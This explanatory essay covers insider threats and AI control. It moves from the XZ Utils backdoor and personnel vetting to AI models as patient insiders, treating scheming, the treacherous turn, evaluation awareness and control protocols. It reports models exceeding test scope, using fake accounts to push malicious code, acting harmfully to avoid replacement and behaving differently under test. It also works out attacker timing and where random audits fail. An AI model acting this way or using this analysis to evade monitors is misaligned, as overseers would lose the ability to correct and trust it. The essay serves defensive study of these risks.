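Suppose an administrator at the laboratory runs a program that copies 10 megabytes of the secret file a day, and the administrator deletes the program's entries from the download records each evening. During a two-week absence, 14 days of entries accumulate where a colleague can see them. Any login to the administrator's account during the absence also breaks a fixed rule, so it can set off an alarm at once.

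The XZ Utils backdoor needed upkeep too. On 4 March 2024, users of Red Hat's systems began seeing errors it caused. Within five days, Tan had published a misleading explanation and a corrected backdoor. If Tan had been on a two-week leave and locked out when the errors appeared, somebody else would have had to investigate them. But leave does nothing against an insider who hasn't acted yet, or whose program needs no attention.

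ACFE found that frauds had a median loss of $65,000 and lasted a median of 8 months at organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at those without. This is weak evidence that leave itself made the difference, because all 18 controls in the study were associated with lower losses. Organisations with a code of conduct also lost half as much as those without one. A written code is unlikely to halve fraud, so well-run organisations probably have more of all these controls. Frauds by people who refused to take holidays lasted a median of 18 months, compared with 12 months overall, which fits the regulators' reasoning more directly.

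### Continuous vetting

The background check in the laboratory's table of controls is ten years old by the end of the horizon. The US government used to deal with aging checks by repeating its investigations every ten years for a Secret clearance and every five for Top Secret, according to Joint Base San Antonio. It has now almost entirely replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting. *Continuous Vetting*, from DCSA, the US agency that runs most of these checks, describes automated searches for cleared people in criminal, terrorism and financial databases and in public records. Investigators follow up any alert that seems valid.

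The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that the old system of scheduled reinvestigations ended in June 2026, with a few exceptions. The number of reinvestigations scheduled per quarter had already fallen from 7,716 in early 2025 to 73. Contractors with clearances must instead submit a new questionnaire every five years, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026).

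Continuous vetting finds some problems sooner. DCSA (2021) reported catching them 7 years and 1 month before the next reinvestigation was due for Secret clearances, and 2 years and 7 months before for Top Secret. The Top Secret figure is about half the old five-year cycle, as expected if problems arise at random times, so it mainly reflects the long gap between the old reinvestigations. ClearanceJobs reports that in fiscal 2021 the system produced 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, mostly for crime or money trouble, and that 8,000 of those people had not reported the problem themselves as the rules require.

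But these databases record problems such as unpaid bills and arrests, so a planted insider who avoids both produces no alerts. Continuous vetting raises the chance of noticing a slip but leaves the first row of the table unchanged. Criminal records also miss many ordinary offenders. In ACFE's cases, 88 percent of the perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge, and 88 percent of employers' background checks on them came back clean. These figures make checks look worse than they are because they exclude applicants whom checks screened out. Still, employers referred only 54 percent of cases to law enforcement, so many offenders can move to a new job with a clean record.

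Handling the alerts also takes work. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, 92 percent of them low-risk, and that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' staff from moving to new positions. The Performance Accountability Council rates the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

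### The cost of distrust

Strict controls on people with long, clean records may drive away the honest majority and do more harm than they prevent. The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs rather than go through vetting. Volunteers can leave even more easily. XZ Utils was vulnerable because its sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, was tired, and a rule that made his work harder could have made him hand over control sooner.

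A two-person rule would also have needed a second person, and the obvious candidate in 2022 was Tan. Companies that depend on free software can pay independent reviewers, or examine and build the software themselves, so that the extra work doesn't fall on volunteers.

Inside the laboratory, the time spent on reviews depends on how many actions the rules cover. If administrators make 40 changes a week to the machines that protect the secret file, and each takes a colleague 15 minutes to check, the reviews take 10 hours a week. Requiring the same check for every document that 5,000 people edit would nearly stop their work.

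Starting a review because someone seems disloyal amounts to an accusation. The laboratory can avoid this by applying the same rules to everyone who can change the signing key, including the director. Covering everyone also protects honest veterans, whose accounts an outside attacker would most like to steal.

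## AI models as attackers' tools and as insiders that could wait

Whoever used the name Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for 28 months before planting the backdoor. An operation this long is expensive because the attacker has to pay skilled people, who get bored and change jobs. An AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can do some of the same work for much less money.

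Campbell (2026), the enterprise security director at Inde Technology, argues in *Collapsing grace period* that almost every control in use assumes defenders can slow an adversary down, and that this assumption fails against tools that don't tire. Campbell advises relying on controls that stop an action. This goes a little too far, because a delay is still useful when somebody acts during it, but the argument does hold for delay controls that nobody follows up.

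### The price of waiting

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the Fable 5.2 model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose an attacker has an AI agent check every day whether a foothold still works and whether anything around it has changed. If the agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 each time, a check costs 20 cents, and ten years of daily checks cost about $730. Checking a thousand footholds daily would cost $73,000 a year. If a person needed ten minutes for each check, the same work would take more than 20 people working eight hours every day.

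Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it. An attacker would probably run a freely available model instead, so the price is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs.

Cheap upkeep also changes when an attacker should strike. Axelrod and Iliev's formula doesn't charge the attacker for holding on to a resource. Suppose a completely patient attacker has access that never fails but works only once, and pays c for each further year of waiting. The value of waiting for stakes of at least T is then

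G(T) − c × [1 ÷ Pr(s ≥ T) − 1].

In the dice example, if c is 0.6, the attacker should strike at stakes of at least 4, which takes two years on average. If c falls to 0.1, the attacker should wait for a 6, which takes six years on average.

### Copies in place of time

Anyone who can run one AI agent can run many, if they can pay for the computing. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A thousand agents can make as many tries in a day as one agent makes in a thousand days, so they have the same chance of success.

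Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of finding a usable flaw in the laboratory's firewall software, which the attacker can buy and study in private. One agent would need 19 years to reach a 50 percent chance of success, while a thousand agents would need a week if their attempts were independent. Copies of one model probably search in similar places, so the real speedup is smaller.

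Running more copies of an AI agent doesn't help an attacker when the target limits the total number of attempts. If the laboratory allows 100 wrong codes per account in total, a thousand agents attacking the same account have to share those 100. Extra copies also can't make an employee resign sooner or cause old logs to be deleted earlier.

Running many copies of an AI agent weakens scheduled rebuilding. In the earlier example of three firewall layers, an intruder made one try a month, and yearly rebuilding raised the average time to a breach to about 4,900 years. If agents make 100 tries a month, the laboratory has to rebuild every 3.65 days to limit them to the same 12 tries between rebuilds. Even then, the average falls to about 49 years, because each year contains a hundred times as many of these periods, and the chance of a breach within ten years rises from 0.2 to 19 percent. But tries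 against a live firewall can set off alarms. If each try carries the same risk of discovery, making more tries a month saves the attacker time but does not make the attacker harder to detect.

### Evidence from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally discovered how much of an attacker's work an AI agent can do. AISI (2026) describes an incident, identified in July, that occurred during tests of hacking skill. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software maintainer outside the test and created fake accounts to push for its acceptance. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

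Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

The fake accounts resemble "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", who pressed Lasse Collin to accept Tan's help. Somebody had to write those complaints over several months in 2022. The AISI incident is evidence that such work now takes little human effort. It is not evidence that agents are patient, because Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task.

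Human groups already use AI to keep up long deceptions. Campbell relays findings by the security firm Expel about HexagonalRodent, a group aligned with North Korea. Its members use AI tools to make up for weaker English and technical skills, well enough to pass live coding interviews, and some have held remote engineering jobs for months. In three months, the group made about $12 million from more than 2,700 developers' systems. It did not need a new kind of attack to do this. Campbell also warns that security vendors have commercial reasons to exaggerate the threat from AI.

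Defenders can run copies of AI models too. Anthropic increasingly uses one of its models to look for weaknesses in the closed environments where it tests models. No AI agent is publicly known to have maintained a foothold for years, but capable agents haven't existed for that long.

### What persists when a session ends

A model can also be the insider. Laboratories increasingly let AI models write code and run experiments, with access they would otherwise give an employee. But waiting means something different for a model than for a person. A model's weights normally stay the same during use, and each task runs in a session that starts from those weights and whatever text the user or the system supplies. When the session ends, nothing carries over unless it has been stored.

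A model could therefore wait without remembering anything. It would behave well in every session unless a certain kind of opportunity arose, much as the backdoor in the online-shop software did nothing for six years.

| What persists | How long it lasts | What would remove something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a session | Until the session ends | Ending the session |
| Stored memory and notes | Until somebody deletes them | An expiry date |
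| Code the model wrote | Until somebody replaces it, perhaps for decades | A new review or a rewrite |
| Training data the model wrote for its successors | As long as models trained on it remain in use | Removing the data and training again |
| Weights | Until the owner stops using them, and longer in an archive | Retraining or replacing the model |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Mythos Preview, covers two of these routes, hidden flaws in code and tampering with successors' training data. Anthropic considers both unlikely. Changing a successor's aims would take more data than one session can produce, and the altered data would have to get past later reviews, which Anthropic expects to be stronger than today's. Complex plans are also hard to spread among copies of the model, because employees or automatic monitors read the text that passes between them.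 Still, Anthropic rates its current checks on training data as only a weak safeguard.

### Why a model might wait

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". An AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers cooperates while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. It acts on its own aims only when nobody can stop it. Until then, its behaviour looks the same as that of a safe system.

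Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether ordinary training could produce such a model. Carlsmith's "schemer" performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It has to understand that it is in training, have aims that extend beyond the current training task, and conclude that performing well now will serve those aims. Carlsmith's personal estimate was that a goal-directed model capable enough to scheme, and trained with standard methods, would have about a 25 percent chance of being a schemer.

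The argument fits Axelrod and Iliev's conditions for waiting. A model that expects people to trust it with more next year has a further reason to wait. Anthropic accepts this possibility in its *Alignment Risk Update*. A model that couldn't risk discovery might do nothing noticeable for many months after release, and its clean record would then not be enough evidence that it is safe.

### Why it might not

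Models don't stay in use for long. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos 5 and 5.1 in between. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each month, it has a 28 percent chance of still being in use after a year. If P is 28 percent and S is half of P as in the dice example, even a completely patient model should act at once, whatever the stakes.

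The answer changes if the successor has the same aims, since it could use the opportunity itself. If nine out of ten successors share those aims, the chance that a model with them is still in place after a year rises to 89 percent, and the best threshold rises from 1 to 4. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether aims pass from one model to the next, and nobody knows how often they would. Anthropic says that training a new model on an old one's output often passes on the old model's tendencies, but an aim that arose by accident in one training run might not arise in the next.

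A model may also have no lasting aims. The misconduct Anthropic found in Mythos Preview mostly served the model's current task. It occasionally ignored instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle, usually openly. Fewer than 2 in a million of its responses involved dishonesty about such actions or attempts to make them harder to notice. A model like this is dangerous in the same way as a reckless employee, but it has no reason to wait.

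Finally, many copies find it hard to act just once. Suppose each of n copies independently has a probability p of acting when it gets a good opportunity. The chance of exactly one act is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1).

If each of n copies of a model has a chance p of acting, the chance that exactly one acts is largest when p is 1/n, and for a large number of copies that maximum is about 37 percent. Anthropic uses the result to argue that a model that attacked at all would probably do so repeatedly, which makes discovery more likely. The argument is weaker than it looks, because at that value of p, if any copy acts, there is a 58 percent chance that only one does. The chance falls to 16 percent if each copy is three times as likely to act. Copies that meet the same situation also aren't independent, because they run on the same weights.

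### Preserved weights and urgency

In some tests, models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it. Partly in response, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, but does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

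The promise to keep retired models' weights gives a model less urgent reason to act before it is replaced. This should make desperate acts less likely, but it could also make waiting more attractive to a model with lasting aims. Archived weights do nothing until somebody runs them again, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available at some point. The laboratory should treat a revived model like an old backup and examine it with current tools before giving it any access. It is not yet known whether the promise has changed how any model behaves.

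### How little direct evidence there is

There is no confirmed public case of a deployed model holding back for months and then acting on a hidden aim. Anthropic found no sign of such aims in Mythos Preview. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that don't reliably act as intended) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that "low" is still right for the November model.

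The lack of cases is only modest reassurance, since a model that was waiting would produce none. It is still some evidence, because models are used so much that even rare slips would probably show up. If a waiting model had a one-in-a-million chance of a visible slip in each session, ten million sessions would almost certainly contain at least one. Anthropic similarly argues that its earlier models lacked the skill to hide lasting aims through so much use. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than its predecessor.

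Tests provide less evidence than their number suggests, because models often recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, by Anthropic's own investigations, Mythos 5.2 is the most aware of its situation among the company's recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of tests affects its confidence in a model's safety. Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to measure this awareness, since Anthropic had already written that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and that the model didn't always express it.

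cheema also discusses a measurement that doesn't depend on what the model says. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes it better or worse.

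Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If every test is informative, the laboratory can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model misbehaves in less than 0.3 percent of such situations. If 43 percent of the tests provide no information about real use, the limit rises to about 0.5 percent. This would matter little if the model recognised tests at random, but it would be a serious problem if the model mainly recognised the tests that offered it something worth waiting for, because the remaining tests would involve only minor temptations.

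The investigations of the AISI incident ran into this problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had realised they were in a test. Good results in more tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

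### Changes to AI control protocols

An AI control protocol is a set of rules and checks meant to keep an AI system's work safe even if the system has harmful aims. Suppose the laboratory has one model write code and analyse data in 10,000 sessions a day. Most controls against patient attackers still apply to this insider, but it works in thousands of places at once.

#### Totals across sessions and copies

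If each session may read 10 megabytes of the secret file, 10,000 sessions a day can read 100 gigabytes daily and the whole file in ten days. The lifetime budget therefore has to cover all copies of the model together, and it should carry over to new versions. Small risks also add up across sessions. If each session has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful act, the chance of at least one harmful act within a year is 97 percent.

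Blocked actions, like failed logins, need to be counted across all sessions, because a single block in one session looks like an accident. But every session then depends on a central counter, which may fail, and blocks triggered by legitimate work count toward the limit. With 10,000 sessions a day, if one in 1,000 triggers a block by mistake, staff have ten false entries to check daily, which takes two and a half hours at 15 minutes each.

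#### Credentials and memory that expire

Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits the use of a stolen credential. The laboratory can go further by giving each session its own credential that expires when the session ends and that the session can't renew.

Stored memory could expire after 30 days unless a person reads and approves what carries over. Investigators should keep an archive of the expired notes. But if the model has to reread 100,000 tokens about its project in each session, this would cost 80 cents per session at Fable 5.2's price, or nearly $3 million a year for all sessions. Approved notes of 10,000 tokens would reduce this to about $290,000 a year.

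#### Frozen references and random checks

The laboratory should compare each new version of the model with a frozen reference as well as with the previous version. If each release takes 10 percent more unrequested actions than the last, and reviewers accept each rise as small, the tenth release takes 2.6 times as many as the reference. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about tests of dangerous biological skills, in which each model does somewhat better than the last and none crosses the threshold. To maintain the comparison with the reference, the laboratory has to keep writing new tasks of equal difficulty and keep them secret, because published test questions can end up in training data.

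Checks on real work avoid part of the problem with tests. Staff can pick sessions at random after they have ended, so nothing during a session shows whether it will be read. If staff read 2 percent of sessions, they have an 87 percent chance of picking at least one harmful session when there are 100, but only a 2 percent chance when there is one. Random checks are therefore good at finding repeated misconduct but poor at preventing a single disastrous act. Reading 200 sessions a day at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, which is full-time work for more than six people.

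#### Old records and old code

Anthropic's searches of past transcripts show the value of keeping records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, gained unauthorised access to real systems. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth, from January, turned up in August in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

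If the transcripts from January had been deleted after 90 days, nobody could have found the fourth incident in August. If the 9.2 million transcripts averaged 20,000 tokens each, reading them all at Fable 5.2's price would cost about $1.5 million. Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, so a weakness common to the whole family could have affected both the reviewer and the models under review. The laboratory could have a different developer's model repeat part of the search.

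Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. A laboratory that finds such a gap should search the records from that period again.

Anthropic has people review changes to its shared code, and in April a Claude model also checked them for security flaws and for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effect. A later model may find what that one missed. Suppose the laboratory has 10 million lines of AI-written code, at ten tokens a line. Having a model reread all of it would cost about $800, but people would have to check the alarms. One false alarm per 1,000 lines would mean 10,000 false alarms, which would take 2,500 hours to check at 15 minutes each. The laboratory could start with the 100,000 lines that run the key server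 and the isolated network, where checking the false alarms would take 25 hours.

Anthropic also tests fixed rules automatically where it can. For example, if two machines should never be able to exchange data, a test checks that they can't. Such tests work no matter who wrote the code or when.

#### Irreversible powers

A clean record is weak evidence that a model isn't a patient insider, so it shouldn't be enough to earn the model powers whose effects nobody can undo. For the laboratory, these include deleting logs, approving its own changes, sending the secret file outside and editing a successor's training data. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring after the event is unsuitable for such actions. It requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, and it didn't let Mythos Preview manage access permissions.

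If the model makes 40 such requests a day and two people each spend ten minutes on every request, approval takes more than 13 working hours a day. Tired approvers may also start accepting everything, as people did with login prompts on their phones. The laboratory can shorten the list of actions that need approval by making some of them reversible, for example by keeping every deleted file for 30 days.

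Restrictions can also stop useful work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident while it tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. AISI could not resume most of its testing until around the beginning of October.

### What delay is worth if defenders improve

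With AI, defenders could get better tools during a delay. Suppose a model has left a hidden flaw in the laboratory's code, and a yearly review has a 5 percent chance of finding it. If that chance never changes, the flaw has a 77 percent chance of going unnoticed for five years. If the chance of detection doubles every year, that figure falls to 8 percent, and if it halves, the figure rises to 91 percent.

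Doubling is plausible for old code and old transcripts, because they stay the same while the tools for reading them improve. It is less plausible for new models, which may be getting harder to monitor. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that its foundations could erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks.

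Delay therefore helps the laboratory most when it spends the time examining something that doesn't change. The laboratory could study a model for a year before giving it access to the secret file, applying better tools to the same weights as they become available. But at the pace of releases in 2026, the approved model would be several versions old, and the laboratory would have to do its most sensitive work with a weaker model than the latest. Outside attackers also benefit from better tools. If they and the laboratory have the same chance of finding the flaw each year, either is equally likely to find it first, so the laboratory should start its reviews now and repeat them as the tools improve.
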